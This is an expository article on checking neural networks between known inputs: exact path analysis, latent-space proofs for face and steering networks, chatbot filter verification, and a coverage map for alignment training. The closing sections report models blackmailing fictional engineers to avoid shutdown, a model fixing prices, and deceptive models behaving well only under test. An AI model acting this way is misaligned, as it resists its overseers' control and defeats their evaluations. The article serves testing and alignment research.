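Generated test images, like simulated scenes, are single points. If a tester decodes eleven evenly spaced images on the path between two known ones and the network is right on all of them, the ten gaps between them are still untested. If the network is wrong on one stretch covering 4 per cent of the path, all eleven images will fall outside it about 60 per cent of the time. More images shrink the gaps but never close them. For many networks, however, a tester can calculate the output at every point of a path at once.

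In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) calculated the exact behaviour along such paths for a network that advises an aircraft how to turn when another comes near. The network's inputs include the distance and direction of the other aircraft, so a path through these features needs no decoder. In one head-on encounter, they varied only the distance. A plot of sampled points showed the advice "weak left" over a long stretch. The exact calculation found a zone of "strong left" within that stretch that the samples had missed. It also found positions behind the aircraft where the network advised a weak left turn toward an intruder on the left.

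### Splitting a segment into straight pieces

The method, ExactLine, works for networks built from piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU units. Along a straight path, the output of such a network changes linearly except at points where a unit switches on or off.

A network with one input and two ReLU units shows why this is useful. Let t be the position on a path, from 0 to 1, and suppose the right answer is "car" all the way. The network outputs "car" if the score

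s(t) = 10 · ReLU(0.44 − t) + 10 · ReLU(t − 0.46) − 0.1

is positive. At t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the score is never below 0.3, so all eleven tests pass. But the first unit switches off at t = 0.44 and the second switches on at t = 0.46, which divides the path into three pieces. The scores at their ends are:

| t | 0 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 5.3 |

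A straight line that is positive at both ends is positive in between, so if all four scores had been positive, they would have proved the network right on the whole path. Two are negative, and the tester can calculate from the lines that the network is wrong between t = 0.43 and t = 0.47.

With more inputs and layers, ExactLine follows the segment through the network one layer at a time. A layer of weighted sums keeps a straight segment straight. A ReLU layer splits it wherever one of the numbers entering the layer crosses zero. If that number is q at the start of the segment and r at the end, the crossing is at the fraction

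−q / (r − q)

of the way. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with an imaginary loan network that reads an applicant's age and income. The path runs from age 20 and $30,000 a year to age 30 and $50,000. The number entering one unit rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on a third of the way along. The number entering the other falls from 4 to −2, so that unit switches off after two thirds. The result is again three pieces, and a further layer could split each of them again.

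For a classifier with many classes, the tester compares the score of the correct label with the score of every other label at the ends of each piece. The difference between two scores is also a straight line on each piece, so the same argument applies.

A network with l layers of d ReLU units each divides the path into at most on the order of d^l pieces, or about 2,500 for two layers of 50 units. An earlier method that analyses a whole region of the input space has a corresponding upper limit of (2^d)^l, or about 10³⁰ for the same network. In practice, most units never switch along a given path, and ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units.

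Sampling can also give inaccurate averages along a path. A popular way of explaining a network's output adds up the network's gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph. For three CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the usual sampled estimates of this sum were off by 25 to 45 per cent on average.

### A straight segment that bends

A straight path between two photographs in pixel space passes through images that look like double exposures, so a proof about it is of little use. The path should be straight in the latent space instead. If the decoder and the classifier both consist of piecewise-linear parts, together they form one piecewise-linear network, and ExactLine applies to it in principle.

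The difficulty is that the path can have many straight pieces, as the row of nine pixels shows. As the car moves from pixel 2 to pixel 8, first pixel 2 brightens while pixel 3 darkens, then pixel 3 brightens while pixel 4 darkens, and so on. Each step goes in a different direction in pixel space, so a straight segment in the latent space becomes a path with many bends. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, note that better generative models produce more pieces, and that the number can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

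Most verification tools compute a simple convex shape after each layer that contains every value the layer could produce, rather than tracking pieces. If the final shape lies entirely on the right side of the decision boundary, the property holds for everything inside it, including the path. Otherwise, the tool has proved nothing, because the points on the wrong side may not be on the path.

The simplest such shape is a box, which records only a lowest and a highest value for each number. On the moving car's path, each pixel from 2 to 8 is dark at one moment and bright at others, so its range is 0 to 1. The box therefore includes an empty road, the picture in which all of these pixels are bright. A correct network outputs "no car" for that picture, so the tool cannot use the box to prove that the network outputs "car" along the whole path.

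A tighter shape can leave out the empty road, since every picture on the path has the same total brightness and the empty road has more. But any convex shape that contains both end pictures must also contain their average. Mirman and colleagues use this argument against all convex methods. In their example of a face turning from left to right, even the tightest convex method must cover a nonsensical picture of two overlapping faces.

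### ApproxLine: exact where it matters, boxes elsewhere

Mirman and colleagues' tool, ApproxLine, combines the two approaches. It starts with the latent segment and splits it as ExactLine does. When a chain of segments has more than 1,000 points, ApproxLine replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes. It boxes only short segments because a box around a long diagonal segment would include points far from the segment. Each box then passes through the remaining layers as a range of values, which needs only two stored points however many segments it replaced.

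In a small example, a path consists of four segments that cover 20, 20, 20 and 40 per cent of its length in the latent space. A ReLU layer splits the first and third in half, giving six segments. ApproxLine puts the first five into one box, which covers 60 per cent of the path, and keeps the last one exact. This reduces the number of stored points from seven to four. After the final layer, the box lies entirely on the correct label's side of the decision boundary, so the network is provably correct on at least 60 per cent of the path. The remaining segment crosses the boundary. Because this segment is exact, ApproxLine can calculate how much of it is on the correct side and add that to the total.

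The tool offers two guarantees. The deterministic one covers every point on the path, and holds if all the segments and boxes lie on the right side. The probabilistic one gives a lower and an upper limit for the share of the path on which the network is right:

- lower limit = the correct share of the exact segments + the boxes that are wholly on the right side
- upper limit = the correct share of the exact segments + the boxes that are at least partly on the right side

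Suppose the network is right on exact segments covering 90 per cent of the path and wrong on exact segments covering 2 per cent. It is also right throughout a box covering 5 per cent, while a box covering the remaining 3 per cent straddles the boundary. The network is then right on between 95 and 98 per cent of the path. These limits are certain, unlike a confidence interval from sampling. "Probabilistic" refers to picking a latent point uniformly at random from the segment, not to how often the situations occur in use. Equal steps in the latent space also need not turn a head by equal angles.

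### What ApproxLine proved about faces

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young". One network, the attribute detector, had to recognise these attributes in 64-by-64-pixel pictures. The decoder had 74,128 units and the detector 24,676, so the combined network had almost 100,000.

Mirman and colleagues took 100 pairs of photographs, each showing the same celebrity with the same attributes. For each attribute, they calculated the share of the path between the two images on which the detector gave the same answer as at the start. Every method had 60 seconds per pair on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. ApproxLine took less than 30 seconds on average, and its upper and lower limits on that share differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The exact method often ran out of memory, and a fast convex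 method did not prove anything.

Sampling often ran out of time, but its target was demanding. It had to estimate the share to within a range of 0.2 percentage points at 99.99 per cent confidence, which takes about 720,000 decoded pictures if the true share is 95 per cent. A range ten times as wide takes only about 7,200, so sampling may be good enough for a tester who can accept that. Sampling still cannot prove that the share is exactly 100 per cent.

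On MNIST, with networks of similar size, two more precise convex methods also proved nothing for any of 100 pairs. The exact method settled every MNIST case without running out of memory, but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

Two further experiments each used one face. In the first, the path ran from a photograph to its mirror image, so the decoded pictures showed the head at angles in between. None of the 40 attributes depends on the angle, so the detector's answers should stay the same. Even with the worst of four decoders, the method proved this for 32 attributes along the whole path. Computing the limits took less than 50 seconds per decoder.

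In the second experiment, Mirman and colleagues added a moustache to the face by moving it along a direction in the latent space, which they computed from training pictures with and without moustaches. They proved that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stayed constant. The answer for "no beard" was constant on between 83.522 and 83.528 per cent of the path.

That range is extremely narrow, but it does not show what went wrong on the other 16.5 per cent. The detector may have mistaken a moustache for a beard, or the decoder may have drawn a beard along with the moustache, which would make the detector's changed answer correct. Someone has to look at the decoded pictures to tell which happened. Mirman and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and say that a tester can trust the decoder and check the detector, trust the detector and check the decoder, or trust neither and check only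 whether they agree.

The group later presented GenProve in *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) as a verifier for the rich changes that generative models can learn, such as ageing or a new hair colour. GenProve provides the same two kinds of guarantee.

### Paths that change one thing at a time

The moustache example suggests choosing a path along which only the intended property changes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) takes this approach with a framework called GCERT. It represents each kind of change to an image as a direction in the latent space of a generative model, and relies on two properties of that space. *Independence* means that a move along one direction changes only one property of the image. *Continuity* means that a gradual move produces a gradual change, so the path includes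 the intermediate stages.

Results are easier to interpret when each direction changes only one feature. If the direction for "moustache" never affects the beard, a changed answer for "no beard" is an error in the detector. Separate directions also help keep the proof small, because a single change is a line segment, which is far easier to analyse exactly than a region of many dimensions. But the generative model can only provide directions for changes it has learned.

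Rounding to a codebook, as in LATTE, breaks continuity, since the decoded picture stays the same for part of the path and then jumps. This makes an exact check simple. On a straight path, a position in the latent grid never returns to a code it has left. With a 7 by 7 grid and 512 codes, each of the 49 positions changes at most 511 times, so the whole path contains at most 25,040 different pictures, and usually far fewer. A tester could find the network's output at every point on the path by calculating where the changes occur, decoding each picture and running the network on it.

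A list of requirements is more helpful than a list of latent directions to someone who has to approve a network before use. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) therefore proposes a series of unit tests, named after the small, separate tests that programmers write for conventional software. One test might require a face recogniser to be more than 95 per cent accurate while the angle of the face to the camera varies within set limits. The tests vary such features in the latent space of a generative model. The recogniser shares this latent representation and undergoes certified training, so developers prepare it for the proof before it is finished.

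### Proofs for a steering network

A path covers only the situations between two pictures. A steering network has to cope with every right-hand bend, and for that a proof must cover a region. Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, build such regions from the convex hulls of latent points. Their method, SEVIN, has five steps:

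1. Record camera pictures together with the steering values of an automatic driver. The recordings came from CARLA, on a track with a single lane. The researchers reduced each picture to 80 by 64 grey pixels and kept mainly the lane markings.
2. Train a variational autoencoder that represents each picture by eight numbers.
3. Group the latent points by steering value, for example all those between 0.1 and 0.4, where positive values mean right. Take points within two standard deviations of the group's centre and compute their convex hull, a *polytope*. Enlarge it slightly in every direction to allow for small variations.
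4. Connect the decoder D to the steering network F. The combined network, H(z) = F(D(z)), turns eight numbers directly into a steering value.
5. Use a verification tool, α-β-CROWN, to calculate limits for the lowest and highest steering value that H can produce anywhere in the polytope. The check passes if both lie in the permitted range.

Two of the five requirements concerned safety and prohibited the network from steering right anywhere in the polytope for left turns, or left anywhere in the polytope for right turns. The other three concerned performance and required the steering value to stay within −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1 or 0.1 to 0.4 in the corresponding polytope.

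Parameshwaran and Wang checked two steering networks, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18. To test the networks' robustness, they also trained autoencoders on sets that included brightened, darkened or blurred pictures, and built new polytopes from these. The table shows how many of the five requirements each network met.

| Change to the pictures | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
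| Brightness 80 to 120% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 60 to 140% | 4 | 5 |
| Brightness 50 to 150% | no result | 3 |
| Blur over 1 to 2 pixels | 5 | 5 |
| Blur over 3 to 4 pixels | 4 | 5 |
| Blur over 5 to 6 pixels | no result | 5 |

All three NvidiaNet failures involve the same requirement, that steering stay between 0.1 and 0.4 in right-hand bends. At the widest range of brightness, ResNet18 also failed this requirement and the rule against steering left in those bends. The paper's text describes more failures than its results table, including some for ResNet18 under blur. The counts above follow the table.

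Each check took between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds when the pictures were unchanged, and the slowest check overall took 1.8 seconds. The researchers also ran the same tool directly on pixels for the two safety rules with varied brightness, which took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds. The latent version was about 7 to 11 times as fast, even though it also had to analyse the decoder, because it has eight inputs instead of 5,120. The two versions prove different things, since the pixel version covers small changes to each pixel of recorded pictures, while the latent version covers every picture the decoder can produce from the polytope.

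α-β-CROWN encloses values in simple shapes, as do the convex methods that failed on faces, so it probably succeeded here because the task was easier. The average of two pictures of right-hand bends shows two faint lane markings that both curve to the right, and a steering network may well steer right in response. The permitted ranges are also wide.

### When a polytope contains the wrong bends

SEVIN's polytopes depend on an assumption that the check cannot test. Parameshwaran and Wang state as a lemma that every point in a polytope decodes to an image whose correct steering value lies in that polytope's range. They argue that this holds because the corners have this property and the decoder is continuous. Those two conditions do not guarantee it for the other points, for the same reason that an unsafe scene can lie between two safe ones.

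Suppose that along one line in the latent space, the proper steering value is 0.3 at position −1, falls to 0.05 at position 0 and rises to 0.3 again at position 1. Both ends belong to the group from 0.1 to 0.4, so the group's convex hull includes position 0. A correct network steers by 0.05 there and fails the check, while a network that steers too sharply passes. A tester can look for such places by checking whether the latent points of recorded pictures from other groups lie inside the hull. If some do, splitting the hull into smaller polytopes may separate them.

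The result also depends on how the pictures are grouped. Most of the description groups them by the recorded steering value, but one formula selects them by the output of the network under test. Under that formula, a network that swapped left and right everywhere would pass, because every left-hand bend would go into the group for right turns and the network would steer right throughout the polytope.

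As with truncation, the polytope may miss rare bends because it uses only points within two standard deviations of the centre. Enlarging it adds a thin layer on all sides without targeting any particular situation.

### From decoded pictures to real ones

All the proofs that use a decoder hold only for the pictures it can produce, not for all real pictures. For SEVIN, the smallest value of H in a polytope is by definition the smallest value of F on the pictures decoded from that polytope. Parameshwaran and Wang treat this as the smallest value on the real pictures, which is valid only if the decoder reproduces everything in them that affects steering.

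Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, describe how this can go wrong. The decoder may be unable to draw a property, or the encoder may map pictures that differ in that property to the same latent point. For example, if the decoder leaves out glasses, no picture on the path from a face without glasses to the same face with glasses shows glasses. The classifier's answer never changes, and the tool "proves" that glasses do not affect it, although the classifier was never given a picture of glasses.

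Their remedy takes the decoder out of the proof. They divide the network under test into its early layers, which turn a picture into a list of features, and its final layers, which turn the features into an answer. They then add an *encoding head*, a small network that converts the features into latent numbers and can be run backwards. To check a region of the latent space, the verification tool runs the head backwards to get the corresponding features and passes these through the final layers. Leaving out the decoder and the early layers also saves a lot of computation. They use the decoder only to train the latent space and to draw a picture when the tool finds a failure.

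The region can take one of three forms:

- a segment between two pictures, such as an object seen from two angles
- a range along one latent coordinate that the researchers have trained to represent a single property, such as a beard
- a box around one picture, which covers its common variations

The tool's check now includes the original pictures, because their features come straight from the network. But although every latent point corresponds to a list of features, the early layers may not produce that list from any picture, so the tool may report a failure that cannot occur.

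Hanspal and Lomuscio also discuss the objection that the network under test helps to define its own test. Suppose its early layers ignore brake lights. Two pictures that differ only in the brake lights then have the same features, so the segment between them is a single point and the network passes. This correctly shows that the network is stable between the two pictures, even if it should brake for only one of them. A latent region may omit some of the intended variations or include unintended ones. Hanspal and Lomuscio measure how well the region fits, but do not claim to solve this problem.

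A tester who keeps the decoder can make a similar measurement. SEVIN assumes that the steering value for a real picture differs from the value for its reconstruction by at most a small ε, and its developers aim for about 1 per cent of the steering value. If ε is 0.01 and the tool proves that H stays between 0.12 and 0.38 throughout a polytope, the steering value for a real picture lies between 0.11 and 0.39, which meets the requirement of 0.1 to 0.4. This holds for every real picture that the encoder places inside the polytope and whose steering value is within ε of the value for its reconstruction.

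The tester can find out only by sampling whether new pictures satisfy these two conditions. If 300 new, randomly chosen pictures of right-hand bends all satisfy them, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such pictures are exceptions. This estimate applies only to roads and weather like those in the sample.

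## Sentences: when points between embeddings have no clear meaning

A decoder can turn a latent point into some kind of picture, but there is usually no way to turn a sentence embedding back into words. Probably no sentence has an embedding that is exactly the average of the embeddings of "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?". If the network under test takes embeddings as input, the tester can still run it on this average, but working out what the output shows about sentences is much harder.

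Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) call this problem the *embedding gap* in *NLP Verification*. Strictly, the term means that many points in the embedding space don't correspond to any sentence, even though every sentence has a point. They also use it more loosely for other mismatches between embeddings and meaning, such as when two sentences with different meanings have nearby embeddings.

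### Two datasets and thirty coordinates

Casadio and colleagues tested classifiers that could act as filters for a chatbot. One had to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, because proposed laws would require an honest answer. Its dataset, R-U-A-Robot, has 6,800 sentences, half of which are such questions. The other had to recognise medical queries, so that the chatbot could avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 others. The robot questions are mostly variations of one question, while the medical queries cover many subjects.

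The embeddings came from Sentence-BERT, a network trained to place similar sentences close together. The classifier was small, with 30 inputs, a hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs. It correctly classified 93.6 per cent of the robot test sentences and 94.5 per cent of the medical ones.

The researchers drew regions around the embeddings of robot questions and medical queries. They then used verification tools to try to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in a region. Two measures describe the result:

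- *verifiability* = proved regions / all regions
- *generalisability* = new sentences inside at least one region / all new sentences

The new sentences were altered versions of the originals, with typing errors, missing or repeated words, or a different tense. The new medical queries also included versions written by Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. There were 144,500 new robot questions and 11,209 new medical queries.

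### Why small cubes are almost empty

The simplest region is a cube around one embedding, containing every point that differs from the embedding by at most ε on each coordinate. With ε = 0.005, a tool called ERAN verified 88.7 per cent of the cubes for robot questions and 97.9 per cent of those for medical queries. But the cubes contained only 2 per cent of the new robot questions and 10 of the 11,209 new medical queries.

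As with pictures, the problem is the number of coordinates. If an altered sentence had an independent 90 per cent chance of staying within the limit on each of the 30 coordinates, it would land in the cube only 4 per cent of the time. Cubes ten times as wide contained 38 per cent of the new robot questions and 28 per cent of the new medical queries, but at that width ERAN could prove none of the robot cases and only 5 per cent of the medical ones.

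### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues therefore based the shape of the region on the sentences themselves. They made six variants of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" by changing words, embedded all seven sentences, and used the lowest and highest values on each coordinate as the limits of a box.

An example with two coordinates shows the advantage. Suppose the original is at (0.20, 0.50) and two variants are at (0.26, 0.51) and (0.23, 0.49). The smallest box containing all three is 0.06 wide and 0.02 high. A square centred on the original would need sides of 0.12 to include both variants, giving it 12 times the area. The extra area makes a proof harder but includes no more known variants. The researchers also rotated the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, because a box around a diagonal row of points is mostly empty.

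They would have preferred convex hulls, but found that these take too much computation in many dimensions. For a single sentence and its six variants, a hull would be of little use even if it were easy to compute, because the hull of seven points has no volume in 30 dimensions. The box is less precise, but it has volume, so it can contain new sentences.

The table compares the boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05. The proofs come from Marabou, a more precise verifier than ERAN.

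| Sentences | Region | Proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | cubes | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| Robot questions | boxes from word changes | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical queries | cubes | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical queries | boxes from Polyjuice | 61.6% | 28.7% |

For robot questions, the boxes did better than the cubes on both measures, with almost the same average volume. For medical queries, the boxes contained hardly any more new sentences than the cubes, even though their average volume was 200 times as large. However, the verifier could prove more of the boxes.

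Training can make the boxes easier to prove. Casadio and colleagues searched each box for points where the classifier did badly and trained it on those points. This raised the share of boxes proved from 11.7 to 45.1 per cent for robot questions and from 61.6 to 82.2 per cent for medical queries. Adding the altered sentences to the training set instead did not help, giving shares of 11.3 and 38.2 per cent.

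The share of new sentences inside the regions includes those in regions that the verifier could not prove. If the new robot questions were spread evenly over the boxes, only about 22 per cent of them would lie in a proved box, even after the special training. The new sentences are also altered versions of the same originals that the boxes surround, often with the same kinds of change. Independently written questions may be less likely to fall inside the boxes, so a tester should measure generalisability on them too.

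### When a box contains the wrong sentences

A proof about a box is useful only if the sentences inside it belong to the intended class. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which asks about the chatbot's identity. Vicuna, an open chatbot they used to write paraphrases, turned it into "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which drops that question. If both embeddings lie in a proved box, the classifier will label the second sentence wrongly.

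Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's paraphrases from each dataset. For the robot dataset, one judged the original label wrong for 10 paraphrases and the other for 12. For the medical dataset, the numbers were 2 and 0, although one person was unsure about 13 paraphrases. They often disagreed about which labels were wrong, so these figures are rough. If each paraphrase of a robot question had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing class, a box built from five of them would have a 67 per cent chance of including at least one that had changed. The errors probably cluster on difficult sentences, though, which would affect fewer boxes.

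The researchers tried to filter out bad paraphrases by measuring the angle between each paraphrase's embedding and the original's. With Sentence-BERT, the filter kept 67 per cent of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions. The filter can miss a change of meaning, as can the drift measure for generated images.

They also propose a third measure, *embedding error*, the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence of the wrong class. It should accompany the other two, since a region can be proved and still contain a sentence of the wrong class. A low value is only reassuring if the tester has tried many sentences from outside the class, because a region counts as an error only when one of those sentences falls inside it.

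Whether an intruder matters depends on the filter's purpose. If the filter mistakes an ordinary question for a medical one, the chatbot refuses to answer and the user is annoyed. If it mistakes a medical query for an ordinary one, the user may receive dangerous advice. Casadio and colleagues therefore accept some false alarms, but the number can become very large. In a later experiment, they trained the robot classifier on boxes that included Vicuna's paraphrases, using different embedding models. If the test set is half robot questions, like the dataset, their results imply the following:

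| Embedding model | Training | Robot questions found | Other sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | ordinary | 91% | 4% |
| Sentence-BERT | on boxes | 99% | 17% |
| S-GPT, 2.7 billion parameters | ordinary | 87% | 3% |
| S-GPT, 2.7 billion parameters | on boxes | 99.8% | 66% |

A classifier that labelled every sentence a robot question would pass every proof, and the S-GPT classifier wrongly labelled many sentences this way. Verifiability should therefore be judged together with the number of false alarms.

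### Walking from one prompt to another

A large language model also turns its input into embeddings, so a researcher can move gradually from one instruction to another. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) does this with Qwen3, an open-weight model. The experiment changes only the instruction's embeddings and keeps the prompt's worked examples and question fixed. The number of worked examples takes six values, with eight prompts for each. The experiment tests every prompt at 21 points along each of two paths, for a total of 2,016 points.

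At each step, the researchers measured how much the log-probability of the correct output changed. On both paths, the model continued to follow the instruction within a stable neighbourhood, then shifted to other interpretations of it.

This directly measures how a language model behaves between known inputs, but its findings are limited because no text a user could type would produce the points in the middle of the path. It also becomes less clear along the path what the reference answer should be, as it does between a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 9.

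A tester can use real sentences instead of points between embeddings by describing prompts with a few meaningful features. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a language model to score each prompt on how indirect the request is, from a plain question to an elaborate metaphor, and on how much authority the prompt claims. To test the middle of this space, a tester can write a moderately indirect prompt that claims moderate authority, then revise it until the scores fit. The study assumes that behaviour varies smoothly with these scores, which needs checking because two prompts with the same scores can ask for very different things.

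### A map of situations for alignment training

Developers who train a model to behave well face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can't write an example for every situation the model will encounter. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes how the company revised its safety training after experiments in which models from several developers sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Yoav Hollander, examples of good behaviour barely helped, while documents and stories that explained the principles behind it reduced misaligned behaviour more than threefold.

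In Foretellix's *Coverage driven alignment* (2026), Hollander proposes a systematic way to choose those stories. He helped develop coverage-driven verification. According to Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), this became the standard method for checking computer chips and is widely used for autonomous vehicles. Vehicle testers list properties such as weather and road type, and record which combinations they have tested. For alignment, Hollander suggests listing the type of temptation, the model's role, the information it has, the severity of the situation, any complicating factors and the principle at stake.

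Each combination of values is a *bucket*. With six properties and four values each, there are 4,096 complete combinations. Hollander would begin with single properties or pairs and choose the other values at random. Pairs give only 15 · 16 = 240 buckets, and each test counts toward 15 of them. But pairs dilute failures that depend on many properties. If a model fails exactly when five properties have particular values, its failure rate in a bucket for two of those values is 1 in 64.

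Hollander illustrates the map with three buckets:

| Temptation | Role of the model | Tests run, relative to plan | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The first bucket has the lowest failure rate but also the smallest share of its planned tests completed. If the 0.5 per cent came from one failure in 200 runs, the true rate could still be above 2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The failure column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that this bucket is the safest.

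The developer trains the model on a few stories for each bucket, tests it, and adds stories where it fails. The model then goes through long reinforcement learning, where it learns from the results of long tasks such as running a company. Hollander worries that this stage could undo the earlier training, so the developer retests every bucket afterwards. If further training can't repair a failure, the developer returns to the earlier version of the model, improves it, and repeats the expensive reinforcement learning.

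When a test reveals a failure, such as a model fixing prices with a competitor, Hollander recommends varying the scenario to see how far the problem extends, then covering that whole area with new stories. The cause may be too little training in a known bucket or a "spec bug", a situation that nobody thought to include. He suggests reading antitrust cases and corporate scandals for ideas, much as vehicle testers read accident reports.

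The map does not interpolate in the strict sense, because no situation is the average of greed and self-preservation. A new case is "between" the training cases if it combines their feature values in a new way. This avoids points with no clear meaning, since each bucket describes a situation that someone can write down. But the map has no measure of distance between buckets, so it does not show whether behaviour in one is good evidence about behaviour in another.

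### Objections and replies

The Effective Altruism Forum version of Foretellix's *Coverage driven alignment* calls the proposal "a methodology import argument, not a result", and describes its alignment side as "reasoning by analogy". The analogy is weakest for long tasks. A road has a fairly stable set of features, whereas a model that runs companies can enter new businesses and invent strategies, each with its own properties. Hollander calls this "dimension explosion" and considers it perhaps the hardest problem. He suggests making a separate map for each kind of business, or organising the map by kinds of harm, but has not worked out either in detail.

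A commenter named David objects that the map is largely unnecessary if developers want to give a model a good character, since experience does not make human chief executives more ethical. He accepts that it could help detect a decline during reinforcement learning. Hollander replies that the map is meant to show where the model's character training worked and where it failed, not to make the model more ethical. He adds that "be of good character" gives no explicit guidance on price fixing, so a developer who relies on character has more unexamined situations to test.

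The reply is a good argument for using the map in testing, but a less convincing one for using it to choose training stories, because a varied but unplanned collection might teach the same principles just as well.

Another commenter, Yuxin, works on the safety of automated vehicles and sees an evolving map as the most practical way to find out what testers don't know. But a map can show gaps only among the properties on it, as with the autopilots whose tests never began with a red light. Hollander's search for new properties is therefore at least as important as filling the existing buckets. Yuxin also argues that the map could be evidence that a company took reasonable care. Hollander agrees, but points out that AI has no equivalent yet of the investigations and liability that make thorough testing worthwhile for vehicle companies.

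Failure rates are informative when failures are accidental, but a deceptive model is harder to check because it deliberately behaves well in tests. Hollander proposes randomising details that could reveal a test, and admits that this becomes an arms race as models improve. Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (August 2026) uses the map again, in what Hollander calls a "rewind-fix-check loop", but this is still a proposal.

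### Which properties should vary?

Anyone who wants to broaden alignment training has to decide which differences between situations matter. Some should leave the right decision unchanged, such as people's names, the length of the conversation or the industry. Varying these discourages the model from tying good behaviour to one setting, and no one has to work out a new answer for each variation. Other differences, such as who has the authority to give an order, can change the right decision. These need more care because someone has to work out the answer on each side of the change.

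The model may also learn a narrower property than the developer intended. Suppose every training example about honesty involves a claim that the user can check. Being honest and avoiding detectable lies would then produce the same behaviour throughout training, however much the examples vary in other ways. To separate the two, the developer has to recognise that it matters whether a claim can be checked, and include cases where nobody can check.

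It is unclear whether one could identify the right properties from the model's internal features without such guesses. Those features may well include abstract properties such as honesty, but an embedding has thousands of coordinates, and individual coordinates need not mean anything.

### Experiments that would decide it

Two experiments could test these ideas separately. To test the map, a developer could train three copies of one model on the same number of stories. The first copy's stories are chosen without a plan, the second's are spread evenly over the map, and the third's are spread the same way but with some combinations left out. People who have never seen the map then write the test situations. If the second copy fails less often than the first, planning with the map helped. Comparing the second and third copies on the omitted combinations shows how well good behaviour carries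 over to combinations missing from training. Distinguishing a 2 per cent failure rate from a 1 per cent rate takes about 2,300 independent runs per copy, so the long business simulations that interest Hollander most would be expensive to use.

To choose properties for the map, the developer could train one copy of the model only on situations where someone can check its claims, and another on the same number of situations, including some where nobody can. The developer would then test both copies on new situations where nobody can check. If the first copy lies more often, whether someone can check the claims belongs on the map as a property. Repeating the comparison for other properties, such as the length of the conversation, would show which ones affect the model enough to justify the extra stories.
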